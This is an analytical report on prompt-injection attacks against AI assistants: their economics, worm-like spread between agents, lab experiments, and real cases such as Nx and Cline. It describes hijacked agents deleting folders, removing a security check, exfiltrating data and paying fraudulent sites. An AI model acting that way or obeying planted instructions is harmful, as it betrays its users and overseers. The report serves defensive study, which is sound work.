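The number of victims that gangs claimed on their websites rose by 50 percent in 2025. Income per claimed victim therefore fell by about 39 percent, or about a third if Chainalysis identifies enough further payments to bring the 2025 total to $900 million. Some gangs list old or invented victims, so the true fall may be smaller. The pattern continued in 2026. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a record 2,830 victims in the third quarter.

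The access prices come from the company Darkweb IQ, which attributes them to an "oversupply" of cheap access that AI tools and password-stealing programs helped create. Its own counts only partly support this. Private offers of access in the first half of 2025 were 87 to 278 percent above the level of a year earlier, but by November they were 35 percent below it. Access to the most valuable systems also remains expensive, and Rapid7 found that average asking prices rose sharply as sellers concentrated on larger organisations.

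Brokers who sell access to hacked networks received about $14 million in 2025, less than 2 percent of what ransomware gangs collected. The comparison is loose because some gangs don't buy access and brokers also sell to other buyers. Still, as Florêncio and Herley found with passwords, most of the money seems to go to whoever completes the cash-out.

Ordinary people's logins sell for even less. Rapid7 found that the passwords from one infected computer typically sold for about $10 in the first half of 2025. The passwords of the 10,000 victims in the running example would then bring in $100,000, five times what the attack cost. But an attacker would struggle to sell them all for $10 each. Trend Micro's *From Stealers to Systems* describes crowded markets and shrinking resale margins, partly because many accounts now require more than a password. And a criminal who can buy someone's passwords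 for $10 has less reason to spend months working out how to hijack assistants.

Cash-out is only one explanation for falling income. Chainalysis also credits better responses by victims and police action against gangs, either of which could have reduced payments without a glut of stolen access. Some evidence also points the other way. Coveware's *Insider Threats Loom while Ransom Payment Rates Plummet* (2025) reports that the Akira gang attacked many medium-sized companies that year, made low demands and got paid more often than average. In a 2026 Sophos survey, 48 percent of victims with encrypted data paid the ransom. That is about three times Coveware's rate for theft alone, which suggests that victims pay more readily to recover their files than to keep them secret.

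So the fourth premise, that the attacker can turn the findings into money, holds for some victims, but making money this way doesn't scale the way sending messages does. More stolen mailboxes would probably bring in more money in total, but less per mailbox.

### Assistants that can pay

An attacker who hijacks an assistant with permission to spend money could profit without stealing any data. OpenAI's test on its office vending machine came close to this, since the hijacked agent gave away goods for $0.50. How much an attacker gains depends on how the assistant pays.

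If a hijacked assistant pays by bank transfer or card, the attacker faces the same obstacles as before. The bank may reverse the payment, and someone has to open an account to receive the money. An attacker who had thousands of assistants buy from a fake shop would need a merchant account, and complaints would arrive while the payment company was still holding some of the money. Cryptocurrency is more dangerous because nobody can reverse the payment.

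Florêncio and Herley's reasoning also suggests how banks might respond. If banks refunded every payment that a hijacked assistant made, a dishonest customer could hijack their own assistant, have it pay a friend and claim the money back. Banks would therefore have a strong incentive to limit assistants to payments the bank can reverse, or to ask the customer to confirm any others. If banks skip these checks for convenience, cashing out could become as cheap as stealing the access.

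### Attackers who don't need the money

Spies and saboteurs don't need to turn stolen access into money. A spy who hijacks 10,000 assistants succeeds if one of them belongs to the right official, even if the other 9,999 mailboxes would resell for little. For such attackers, k is zero, so they get the full benefit of a fall in the cost of theft. Raz and colleagues expect that states might use AI-run ransomware to destroy data or disable industrial equipment.

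An attack can also cause losses far larger than the attackers' income. *Here's one tally of the losses from WannaCry cyberattack* (Johnson, 2017) reports an estimate by the head of the security company KnowBe4 that WannaCry caused over $1 billion in damage in its first four days. The estimate is rough and comes from a company that sells protection, but it is about 7,000 times what the attackers collected. NotPetya, which followed in June 2017, seemed to be aimed more at destroying data than at collecting ransoms, according to Tom's Hardware's *WannaCry Attackers Empty Their Bitcoin Wallets With Roughly $145,000 Inside*. In 2025, one attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover cost an estimated $2.5 billion, three times the ransoms that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year.

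Florêncio and Herley therefore saw hackers' shift from mischief to profit as good news. Banks have had centuries of practice in stopping fraud, so a hacker who spends a year trying to steal from them will probably do less damage than one who spends a year breaking things.

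## When an attack spreads from one assistant to the next

WannaCry was a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next. It reached hundreds of thousands of computers because each infected computer searched for others to infect. In the campaigns costed so far, the attacker sends every message. An attacker could instead write a message that leads a hijacked assistant to send it on to its user's contacts, whose assistants might then do the same. Security researchers now call such messages worms too.

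### What the attacker would save

If victims' assistants pass the message on, the attacker pays to deliver only the first copies. In the example of a million recipients, each message cost one cent to send and only one in a hundred worked, so sending made up $1 of the $2 that each theft cost before cash-out. Free delivery would therefore cut the $2 by at most half.

Getting past spam filters is probably worth more. At the 2008 price of about $80 per million emails, each of the Storm botnet's pharmacy emails that reached a Gmail inbox would have cost about $1.14, because the filter stopped nearly all the others. A filter should be less likely to stop a message from a colleague's real account. The recipient is also more likely to ask an assistant about a colleague's email than about a stranger's, which matters because EchoLeak worked only if the victim asked about the right subject.

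In return, the attacker gives up control. A mass mailing goes to a list the attacker chose and ends when the attacker stops sending. A worm spreads to the victims' contacts, and one of them may report it to the vendor on the first day. Some attacks fall in between, such as Radware's *ZombieAgent*, an attack on ChatGPT in which the victim's assistant supplied the contacts' addresses but the attacker's server sent the messages.

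### When an attack keeps growing

Whether a worm spreads widely or dies out depends on its reproduction number, R, the average number of new victims that each victim infects. For a message that spreads between assistants,

R = contacts reached × share of recipients with a susceptible assistant × success rate × share of hijacked assistants that copy the message.

Here, a susceptible assistant is one that reads incoming messages and can send its own. Both cases below start with 1,000 hijacked assistants, and all the inputs are invented.

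| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts reached | 100 | 100 |
| Share with a susceptible assistant | 20% | 40% |
| Success rate | 5% | 10% |
| Share that copy the message | 50% | 50% |
| **Reproduction number** | **0.5** | **2** |
| New victims in round 1 | 500 | 2,000 |
| New victims in round 3 | 125 | 8,000 |
| New victims in round 10 | about 1 | about 1 million |

Case B has twice the adoption and twice the success rate of case A. In case A the attack fades after about ten rounds, while in case B it keeps doubling until few people are left to infect.

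An attack with R below one can still be useful to a criminal. The total number of victims, including the first ones, is

first victims / (1 − R).

In case A, 1,000 victims become 2,000. In the example where a mass mailing hijacks 10,000 assistants, an R of 0.5 would double the number of thefts at no extra cost, cutting the cost of preparation and sending from $2 per theft to $1. An R of 0.9 would cut it to 20 cents. Copying therefore saves the attacker money even when R is too low to cause an epidemic.

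The simplest equation for growth over time is

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N).

I is the number of victims so far, N is the number of people the attack could ever infect, and β is the number of other people each victim infects per unit of time at the start. The left-hand side is the speed at which I rises. While I is small, the bracket is close to 1 and the number of victims doubles every 0.69/β units of time. As I approaches N, more and more messages go to people whose assistants the attack has already hijacked, and growth slows to zero. This S-shaped curve is called a logistic curve.

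In this equation nobody ever recovers, so any attack with a β above zero eventually reaches all N people. To get a threshold, the equation needs a term for assistants that stop sending, because a user notices or a vendor steps in. If each hijacked assistant stays active for an average time D, then

dI/dt = βI(1 − I/N) − I/D, and R = β × D.

If each infected assistant infects one new assistant every two days, the message has an R of 2 when infections last four days, but only 0.5 when they last one. The same message can therefore cause an epidemic or die out, depending on how quickly people clean up infected assistants.

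An attack can also spread quickly within one group of assistants even when the average victim across all assistants infects fewer than one other. Suppose a message works well on a tenth of assistants, and their users mostly write to each other, as colleagues in one company do. Each victim in this group infects three others in it, while each victim elsewhere infects an average of 0.1. The average across all assistants is 0.39, but the number of new victims in the group triples every round.

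*Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies epidemic models to misbehaviour that spreads among AI agents. It accounts for differences between kinds of victim with a next-generation matrix, a table of how many new victims of each kind one victim of each kind infects. The overall R is the table's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the number of victims eventually grows each round. The paper also warns that shared causes of failure and repeated contacts can shift the threshold for spread. R therefore has to be estimated for each deployment, and a success rate from a single-step benchmark cannot replace that estimate.

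### Four worms from the 2000s

Ordinary software has already provided several tests of this arithmetic.

| Worm | How it found new victims | Number infected | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU (2000) | Victims' email address books | Tens of millions of computers, by common estimates | Days |
| Code Red (2001) | Random internet addresses | Over 359,000 computers | Doubled about every 37 minutes |
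| Slammer (2003) | Random internet addresses | At least 75,000 computers | Doubled every 8.5 seconds |
| Samy (2005) | Visitors to infected MySpace profiles | Over a million profiles | About 20 hours |

Code Red followed the logistic curve closely. Going from one computer to 359,000 takes between 18 and 19 doublings, which at 37 minutes each is about 11 hours. *Code-Red*, by Moore, Shannon and claffy, reports that the worm took less than 14 hours. Some delay is expected because growth slows near the end. The paper also estimates that the epidemic, including later strains, cost more than $2.6 billion.

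Slammer, also called Sapphire, attacked Microsoft database software. By the same calculation, it could have reached 75,000 computers in two minutes and 20 seconds. It actually took about ten minutes to infect more than 90 percent of vulnerable computers. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains that the worm sent so much traffic that it clogged the networks it was using to spread.

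Slammer guessed addresses at random, and each guess had roughly a one in 57,000 chance of finding a vulnerable computer, since there were 75,000 of them among the 4.3 billion or so internet addresses then possible. But each infected computer tried about 4,000 addresses per second. At that rate it would find a new victim every 14 seconds, and the number of infections would double about every ten seconds, close to what the researchers measured. An email assistant has perhaps a few hundred contacts, and its vendor would notice if it wrote to thousands of strangers a second. A worm that spreads through assistants therefore needs to succeed with a few contacts in every hundred, a much higher rate than Slammer's.

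Slammer also shows that a patch does little good if people don't install it. Microsoft had released one six months before the worm appeared. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues point out that by then it had infected almost every computer it could.

The ILOVEYOU worm is a closer parallel to an assistant that emails its user's contacts. It arrived as an email attachment and, when someone opened it, sent itself to everyone in that person's Outlook address book. Emailing randomly guessed addresses would have reached few people willing to open the attachment. An address book held far fewer contacts, but they knew the sender and so were more likely to open it, which made up for the smaller number.

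The Samy worm spread only within the social network MySpace. Samy Kamkar put code on a profile page, and it copied itself to the profile of any logged-in user who looked at the page. The number of infected profiles doubled about once an hour on average, reaching a million in about 20 hours. MySpace then took the whole site offline and removed the code, which it could do because every infected profile was on its own servers.

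The vendor of a centrally run assistant is in much the same position as MySpace was, and could switch off one ability, such as sending email, while leaving the rest on. Nobody has this power over assistants that people run on their own computers.

### Why large worms became rarer

Worms on this scale became less common after the mid-2000s, mostly because software makers reduced some of the quantities that determine R. In 2000, after ILOVEYOU, Microsoft changed Outlook to block attachments containing programs and to warn users when another program tried to read their address book or send mail. In 2004, an update to Windows XP switched on a firewall by default, so most computers stopped accepting unsolicited connections. Home routers also blocked many of these connections. Automatic updates reduced the number of computers with old flaws.

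Criminals also had less use for worms once they were after money. A worm that disrupts much of the internet draws attention, whereas a quiet botnet can keep sending spam for months. Exceptions include WannaCry and, more recently, the Shai-Hulud worm in software packages.

Some of these protections don't protect an assistant. A firewall has to let email through, and a rule against attachments doesn't stop a planted message that contains only text. Outlook's warning is the most useful precedent, because an assistant that asks its user before writing to a hundred people is much less likely to spread the attack, at least if the user reads the question before agreeing.

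### Experiments with assistants

Research on worms for language models began with simple assistants. In 2024, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi presented Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm. In their abstract, which Schneier reproduces in *LLM Prompt Injection Worm*, they call it "the first worm designed to target GenAI ecosystems". It relied on messages that a model repeats in its own output, which can carry them to other agents. The demonstration took place in a laboratory, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*.

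*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) objects that Morris II involved simplified email assistants and never gained lasting control of an agent. The researchers tested OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run an assistant on their own computers and had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026. They ran unmodified copies on a closed network and measured how often an infected assistant infected another. A trial succeeded only if the second assistant stored the planted instructions permanently, carried them out after a restart and passed them on.

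The attack succeeded in 63 percent of 2,250 trials on five models. The rate was 40 percent for Kimi-K2.5 and 84 percent for MiniMax-M2.5. Each trial allowed up to three attempts, with up to eight exchanges between the assistants in each. On the first attempt alone, the two models' rates were 22 and 62 percent.

The team also started 90 chains to see how far the attack would spread without further help, up to a limit of five assistants. Chains reached four to five assistants on average when a file or web page carried the instructions. They averaged three when each assistant had to rewrite the message, because the wording became vaguer each time. An attack that depends on a model's own writing may therefore eventually stop spreading.

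Zhang and colleagues estimate the reproduction number by multiplying each model's success rate by five contacts per round of messages. This gives 2.0 for Kimi and 4.2 for MiniMax, both well above one, but the five contacts are a guess. With one contact per round, the average success rate of 63 percent would give 0.63.

These values of R also cover only one round, and an infected assistant can infect others in later rounds. In the team's projection for 40,000 installations, if owners clean up 5 percent of infected assistants each round, the worm ends up in at least 95 percent of the installations. If owners clean up half each round, it still settles at 37 to 58 percent, depending on the model.

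This assumes that assistants keep contacting new ones. At a 5 percent clean-up rate, an assistant stays infected for 20 rounds on average and could contact 100 different assistants. But people mostly write to the same contacts. If an assistant's five contacts never changed, it could infect at most four of them, since the fifth would be the one that had infected it. Zhang and colleagues expect a real worm to spread more slowly than theirs, because real channels carry other traffic and people may notice odd requests.

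Preventing the assistants from running commands stopped the worm's harmful action but barely reduced its copying, so assistants kept passing on the message while appearing healthy. Running the assistants' tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off area whose contents the computer later discards, stopped the attack completely because the planted instructions could not survive a restart. None of the 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files that the researchers found online had sandboxing switched on.

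The attack also worked on a program other than OpenClaw. Hermes Agent blocked the original versions every time, but after the team adapted the attack to it, 57 percent of trials succeeded. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) likewise reports a worm that spread between different agent programs through files, without anyone clicking anything.

### Spread through shared documents

In these experiments, agents could contact each other directly, but *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) examines assistants that cannot. Each simulated person had an assistant with its own private memory, and the assistants were linked only by the documents their users exchanged at work or in private life. To spread, an attack had to enter an assistant's memory from one document, stay there, and then get into a later document that someone else's assistant would read.

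The researchers planted one infected document in each of 36 simulated groups of three to 12 people. They ran every group twice with each of four models.

| Model | Assistants that stored the attacker's goal | Runs in which a chain reached a fourth assistant | Clean assistants that took up the goal after reading an infected document |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 24% | 69% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 44% | 76% |
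| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 61% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 76% | 100% |

The values in the last column are very high. The attack spread less widely because assistants seldom came across an infected document, rather than because they resisted one. Across models, only 18 to 55 percent of the documents that clean assistants read were infected, because infected assistants often failed to reproduce the attack in what they wrote.

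In 12 larger runs with 30 people and three infected documents each, the attack reached 60 to 80 percent of assistants that used GPT-5.6 Luna and at least 90 percent of those that used GPT-OSS-120B or DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each assistant infected early in a run went on to infect 1.3 to 2.1 others on average. This number, R, later fell below one as the attack ran out of uninfected assistants.

This is the best published measurement of R for assistants, since it comes from counted infections rather than an assumed number of contacts. The simple equation predicts that the number of victims will double at regular intervals in the early stage, but it rose in roughly a straight line, by about one assistant every two time steps. People shared documents only as often as their tasks required, which slowed the attack.

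Victims also varied widely around this average. In these runs, 53 percent of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 69 percent of all transmissions. If each victim has a 53 percent chance of infecting nobody, an attack that starts with one victim will end there more often than not. If it starts with ten independent victims, the chance that none of them infects anybody is below 0.2 percent. The 53 percent includes assistants infected late, when few clean ones were left, so an early victim probably has a better than 47 percent chance of infecting somebody.

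Documents also remain infectious for a long time. In one run with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a single document kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and led to 22 of the 30 infections. Clearing an assistant's memory doesn't end such an outbreak, because a file in a shared folder can reinfect it. D in the equation therefore has to include how long the documents last.

The study's setup favoured the attacker because everyone in a simulation used the same model, and the researchers had tuned the attack to that model beforehand. Tuning was much more expensive for stronger models. It took 4,002 test jobs for GPT-5.6 Luna, and the team stopped work on Grok 4.6 after 571 because of the cost, when about a fifth of runs were reaching a second assistant. The researchers expect strong models to make such attacks more expensive to find, but not impossible. If each job cost $10, the search on Luna would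 have cost about $40,000, a fixed cost of four cents per person in a campaign that reached a million people.

In the main version of the attack, the attacker also had to keep a server running for infected assistants to contact. Between 96 and 100 percent of infected assistants sent documents to this server, so the attack stole data as it spread. A worm of this kind still costs the attacker money to run, and defenders can cut it off by blocking the server's address.

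Microsoft's Copilot for Word has a related weakness. Willison (2026), in *AI Worming through Word*, describes how Håkon Måløy got Copilot to copy hidden instructions from a source document into the document it was helping to write. The new document could then infect others, even without the original. Måløy gave Microsoft 144 days to fix the problem before publishing, but as of July 2026 no fix covered every form of the attack. The worm spreads only when a person uses an infected document as source material in Copilot, so it would probably move at the pace of office work.

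### What OpenAI found

On 25 September 2026, OpenAI published "Self-replicating prompt injections exist". GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find attacks, had produced messages that made an agent both do something harmful and copy the message into its output. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) dates the discovery to 27 June and reports that agents put the copies in places including emails, files, code comments and the office messaging service Slack. In one example the agent deleted a folder of reports before copying the message, and in another it removed a security check from a program.

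OpenAI's examples show a single simulated agent copying the message. They don't show a second agent receiving the copy and passing it on, so they give no value for R. The company knew of no case outside its training and testing environments.

OpenAI had also asked for the copying. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report that quotes the post, the attacks had to get the model to repeat them somewhere public. The result is therefore evidence that a capable attacker can find self-copying messages by looking for them, not that ordinary planted messages tend to start copying themselves. The models that failed were research versions based on GPT-5.4-mini and, in the Slack example, GPT-5.5. OpenAI has since added self-copying attacks to the training of future models and expects those models to resist them better.

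These attacks differ from a worm that Live Science reported in June 2026, which carries an AI model, uses it to choose its attacks, and breaks into computers whether or not their owners use an assistant. A message that spreads between assistants uses the victims' models, so it can be as short as an email. A worm that carries its own model has to move a very large file and find computers powerful enough to run it.

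### Miessler's prediction

The security writer Daniel Miessler thinks a worm could be the first really large attack that AI makes possible (*I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, 18 August 2026). He expects openly available models to match GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 by early 2027, and most people to have connected an AI system to their email and texts by then. In his account, attackers have been collecting addresses and other ways to reach these systems, and are waiting until enough people use them. They will then release messages that work on all the leading models. Each message will steal the victim's data and send itself to the victim's contacts.

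The claim that attackers are holding back is the hardest to test. Miessler gives no evidence for it, and there would also be no attacks if nobody had made such preparations. Attackers who wait also risk the vendor fixing the flaw first, as Microsoft did with ReLeak. But the argument hardly depends on this claim, because Storm's operators already had address lists for hundreds of millions of emails in 2008, and a worm with R above one needs only a few addresses to start.

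Attackers may not have to wait for better open models either. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, people steered Muse Spark 1.3, an existing model from Meta, as it searched for attacks. Open models would mainly help attackers who want to avoid a provider's monitoring.

The premise that one message will work on all the leading models is more doubtful. *Share-Borne AI Virus* used a separately tuned message for each model. The attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition often worked on other models too, but none of them had to copy itself. A worm might not need a universal message, because a message that works on only one assistant can spread within a company or profession where that assistant is common enough.

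How many people need to use assistants depends heavily on the success rate. With 100 contacts and a copying share of 50 percent, both invented, R reaches one when

share of contacts with a susceptible assistant = 1 / (50 × success rate).

| Success rate | Where the rate comes from | Share of contacts needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.21% | GPT-6 Astra, average of OpenAI's indirect attacks | Impossible; R is 0.1 even if everyone has one |
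| 3.77% | GPT-5.6 Sol, average of OpenAI's indirect attacks | 53% |
| 50% | Claude Opus 4.5, attacks that had already beaten it once | 4% |
| 69% | GPT-5.6 Luna, documents infected by an attack tuned to it | 3% |

The rates in the first two rows are averages over many attacks, but an attacker would release only the best one. The other two rows are therefore closer to what a well-prepared worm might achieve, if its author can find a message that works that well on the newest models. Miessler's forecast depends mostly on whether attackers can keep finding such messages at a price they will pay. He expects attackers to gain on defenders as open models improve, but GPT-6 Astra resisted attacks much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, which is evidence against this.

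Adoption also affects speed. Many assistants read a message only when their user asks for something, so one round of infection might take hours. In case B, ten six-hour rounds would take two and a half days, which gives a vendor more time than MySpace needed in 2005. If assistants read and answer mail as it arrives, and a round takes ten minutes, ten rounds take an hour and 40 minutes. A vendor that stopped the worm within an hour, about as quickly as many sites began blocking Slammer, would limit it to six rounds and about 127,000 victims. After ten rounds, it would have reached about two million.

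Miessler acknowledges that if attackers take everything at once, people will notice and change their passwords. Attackers who quietly use a few stolen passwords may go undetected for much longer. But a message that keeps copying itself to everyone's contacts is hard to hide, and the people who turn stolen access into money can handle only a limited number of victims before the passwords stop working. A criminal who wants money may therefore do better with a limited mailing, or with a message written to stop after a few rounds. A worm that spreads without limit is more useful to someone who wants to publish or destroy private files, since neither requires the victims to remain unaware for long.

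## What has been seen outside the laboratory

As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly reported a campaign in which criminals hijacked thousands of people's assistants with planted messages. Many related cases exist, but they prove different things.

A researcher's demonstration, such as EchoLeak, proves that an attack can work on a real product, but not that any criminal has found the same flaw or could profit from it. Instructions planted on live websites or in real emails prove that somebody is attempting an attack, though they may never have fooled an assistant. Only a case with confirmed victims proves harm, and even then the assistant may have contributed little to it.

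Demonstrations are the most common type of case seen outside the laboratory. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) counts four in about ten days of July 2026. In one, the company Manifold Security found that any other browser extension could make Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, read the user's Gmail, documents and calendar. The attacker would first have to get a harmful extension into the victim's browser, which costs more than sending an email. This group also includes the flaws that Salesforce fixed in August 2026 in Agentforce, its platform for building business assistants.

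Researchers publish the attacks that work, usually after the vendor has had time to fix the flaws. A long list of demonstrations is good evidence that skilled people keep finding flaws, but weak evidence of how many of those flaws criminals could use today.

### Google's search of the public web

Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month, to find out what real attackers were doing (*AI threats in the wild*, April 2026).

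Most of the suspicious text was harmless, because security articles and research papers quote attacks to explain them. A Unit 42 report on planted instructions begins with a warning to AI agents not to follow the examples below. A simple search could flag that page twice, once for the examples and once for the warning.

Google therefore used software to search for well-known phrases, then used its model Gemini to judge what the text was for and whether it fitted the rest of the page. People then checked the results.

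Most of the remaining instructions came from site owners who wanted to improve AI summaries of their pages, promote a business, keep AI systems away or play a joke on them, for example by changing the AI's tone. A small number were meant to obtain private data, and some were meant to make an assistant delete its user's files. These were crude, and Google's published example of data theft came from a site owner who was experimenting. Google found no significant number of attacks that used the more advanced methods researchers had published in 2025.

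Google also compared several monthly copies of the archive and found 32 percent more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace, the number would triple in a year. Google did not give the counts, so the rise could have been from 100 cases to 132 or from 100,000 to 132,000. Its malicious category also includes pranks and experiments, so the increase is better evidence of growing interest than of growing theft.

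### How rare attempts at theft are

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from Common Crawl's October 2025 collection for nearly 4,000 phrases. The researchers judged 12,075 of the 27,860 matches to be real instructions to AI systems. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

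The team then added cases from two search engines for internet-connected servers, which brought the total to 15,387. An instruction could have more than one aim.

| Apparent aim | Instructions |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it write nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protect personal information or copyright | 4,093 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is an AI | 3,096 |
| Unclear | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, person or source | 1,521 |
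| Steal data | 13 |

Thirteen instructions, fewer than one in 1,000, were attempts to steal data. Nine of them targeted only the assistant's own operating instructions, and the other four targeted secrets.

The sites' own operators had written almost four-fifths of the instructions. Among pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66 percent already contained the instruction then. Criminals' websites seldom survive that long, so this looks more like a dispute between website owners and the companies whose software copies their pages than like crime.

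Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the instructions by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. The models followed the planted instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6 percent. The rate was 4.2 percent for small models and 0.6 percent for commercial models such as GPT. The rate for small models reached 8 percent when they received the page as plain text, without the formatting that can reveal that a passage is hidden.

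These rates somewhat overstate how well the models resisted, since some attacks failed only because the page was too long for the model. The models also had no tools, so the test could not show whether an assistant would have sent data out. Still, the attacks people had planted in real pages worked much less often than the best attacks from the Gray Swan competition did when organisers reused them.

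### Shared templates

In the same week as Google, the security company Forcepoint published ten cases of indirect prompt injection from live websites. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani describes pages containing instructions for AI assistants, including one to send $5,000 through PayPal, one to provide a secret key and one to delete files. Sewani identified no victims.

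Several of the ten don't look like crimes. One instruction asked AI systems to promote the site's owner and to mention cows. Another was labelled a joke, though Sewani took the label to be a disguise.

Sewani also found the same wording on several sites and inferred that organised groups were sharing tools. Wording also repeats in the data Khodayari and colleagues collected, where 54 templates account for 95 percent of the instructions. But the most common template is only a request for random numbers, and another appears on 1,018 servers, almost always once on each. Site owners who copy a snippet from each other or install the same software would produce this pattern without any criminal organisation. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

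Neither company's search of the public web covered email, calendars or shared company documents, and Google's also left out most social media. Both would have missed an attack like EchoLeak, the kind that should worry people most. A website can also send planted instructions only to AI agents and show everyone else, including an archive's software, a harmless page. Barracuda has found real phishing emails with hidden instructions for AI assistants, but nobody has published a count for email comparable to the one for web pages.

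### A scam that asks assistants for three dollars

Two campaigns in 2026 were closer to ordinary crime. SecurityWeek's *Prompt Injection Attacks Trick AI Agents Into Making Crypto Payments* (2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found both on fraudulent websites.

In one campaign, a website posed as documentation for software that programmers might need. The attacker hid text on the site telling AI agents that the software required a $3 licence, payable by card or in ether, a cryptocurrency. The attacker also had ten projects on GitHub that linked to similar sites. The other campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and tried to convince AI systems that the fake site was the real one. It did not ask them to pay, so any theft would presumably have come later, when a user trusted the link.

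For *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, Zscaler built an agent that could browse and make payments, gave it no spending limit and ran it with 26 models in a test environment without real money. Four of the 26 models paid the $3, two of them Meta's Llama models and two Google's Gemini models. In the DeBank test, no model accepted the fake site when it could also see the real one. When the real site wasn't available, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake one in one version of the test and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in another.

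Zscaler did not confirm any losses, although SecurityWeek's headline could give the impression that real assistants had paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments larger than the site asked for, which Zscaler thinks may have come from earlier attacks. *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in the OECD's incident database with an AI-written summary, states that the campaigns caused financial losses, which Zscaler's findings don't support.

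Even a payment of exactly $3 would not have proved that an assistant was fooled, because the licence page showed the same offer to human programmers. The attacker needed a fraudulent website anyway, so adding hidden text to target assistants as well cost almost nothing. The site can still make money from people if no assistant ever pays.

A user might let an assistant spend $3 without asking first, but the attacker would need more than 3,300 such payments to recover the $10,000 spent on preparation in the running example.

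### Tools for sale

Criminals can now also buy tools that put hidden instructions into emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Proofpoint's *Notes from Underground* describes such tools on closed criminal forums, with subscriptions starting at about $150 a month. For a subscriber who sends a million messages in a month, that is less than 0.02 cents per message.

The price is weak evidence that the tools work. The examples Proofpoint published mainly show ways to hide text from people. An attacker also has the harder task of writing text that a well-trained model will follow, and Proofpoint doubted that an assistant would even process the instruction in one of the PDF files. An asking price also doesn't prove that anyone bought the tools, a problem that applies equally to the stolen bank logins that Florêncio and Herley examined.

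According to *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026), Proofpoint had not established that criminals were using these techniques widely when it published its findings in July 2026. The company does mention one real case, which Unit 42 had found earlier that year. A scam page contained hidden text meant to get it past an AI system that reviews advertisements. The attacker only wanted a cheaper way to reach human victims and had no interest in private files.

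### Nx

The clearest case with confirmed victims began on 26 August 2025. Attackers published altered versions of Nx, a set of tools for building software, on npm, a public library from which programmers download code. *The s1ngularity npm Attack* (2025), a blog post, reports that the affected packages had 5.5 million downloads a week and that the altered versions were available for about four hours.

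A script ran as soon as somebody installed one of the compromised Nx packages. According to Kaspersky's *Serious NX build compromise*, it looked for cryptocurrency wallets, private keys and the access tokens that let programs log in to services such as GitHub. If the script found the command-line version of Claude, Gemini or Amazon Q on the computer, it prompted that assistant to search for these items. *NPM Ecosystem Suffers Two AI-Enabled Credential Stealing Supply Chain Attacks* reports that the script ran the assistants with their permission checks turned off.

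The script then used the victim's GitHub account to post the stolen data, lightly disguised, in public repositories. GitHub disabled these repositories the next morning, about eight hours after the first ones appeared. The attack continued on 28 and 29 August, when somebody used stolen tokens to make victims' private repositories public, according to *Malicious Nx packages used in two waves of supply chain attack*.

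*The s1ngularity npm Attack* reports a total of 2,180 GitHub accounts, 7,200 projects and 2,349 working credentials. Its subtitle overstates the role of the victims' AI assistants by claiming that they hacked the victims. The malicious script was already running on the computer and could have opened the same files without an assistant. It used an assistant only where it found one, so at most 2,180 victims had assistants that helped.

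The script entered its instructions where the user normally types, so the attack also involved no indirect prompt injection, in which an assistant reads a stranger's message and mistakes it for a command. The Nx attack therefore provides no evidence of how often planted messages work.

The Nx attack supports the premise that a victim's assistant can search for secrets. Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* quotes a researcher who compares the method to "living off the land", which means attacking a computer with trusted programs already on it. The attackers could describe what they wanted in ordinary language instead of writing code for every place a secret might be, and the victims paid for the computing. But somebody first had to break into the Nx project, so the assistants saved the attackers little of the total work.

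### Cline and Shai-Hulud

Planted text probably played a part in the compromise of Cline, an AI coding assistant, in February 2026. The project used another AI system to sort bug reports, which anyone could post on its public GitHub page. The security researcher Adnan Khan showed that an attacker could use text in a bug report to take over this system and steal the credentials used to publish Cline. About a week later, somebody used a stolen credential to publish an altered version of Cline on npm.

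That version was available for about eight hours, and people downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. Without asking the user, it installed OpenClaw, the assistant that Zhang and colleagues used in their worm experiments. OpenClaw is not malicious in itself, and there is no public evidence that the attacker stole anything from those users. But with Cline's publishing credential, the attacker could have installed something much worse.

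The Cline attack is closer than the Nx attack to the one Willison described, because an assistant read text from strangers while it had access to something valuable. But the attacker needed to hijack only one assistant. The attack then reached thousands of people through ordinary software distribution, whether or not the planted text would have hijacked their own assistants. One assistant that can publish popular software may be worth more to a criminal than thousands of personal mailboxes.

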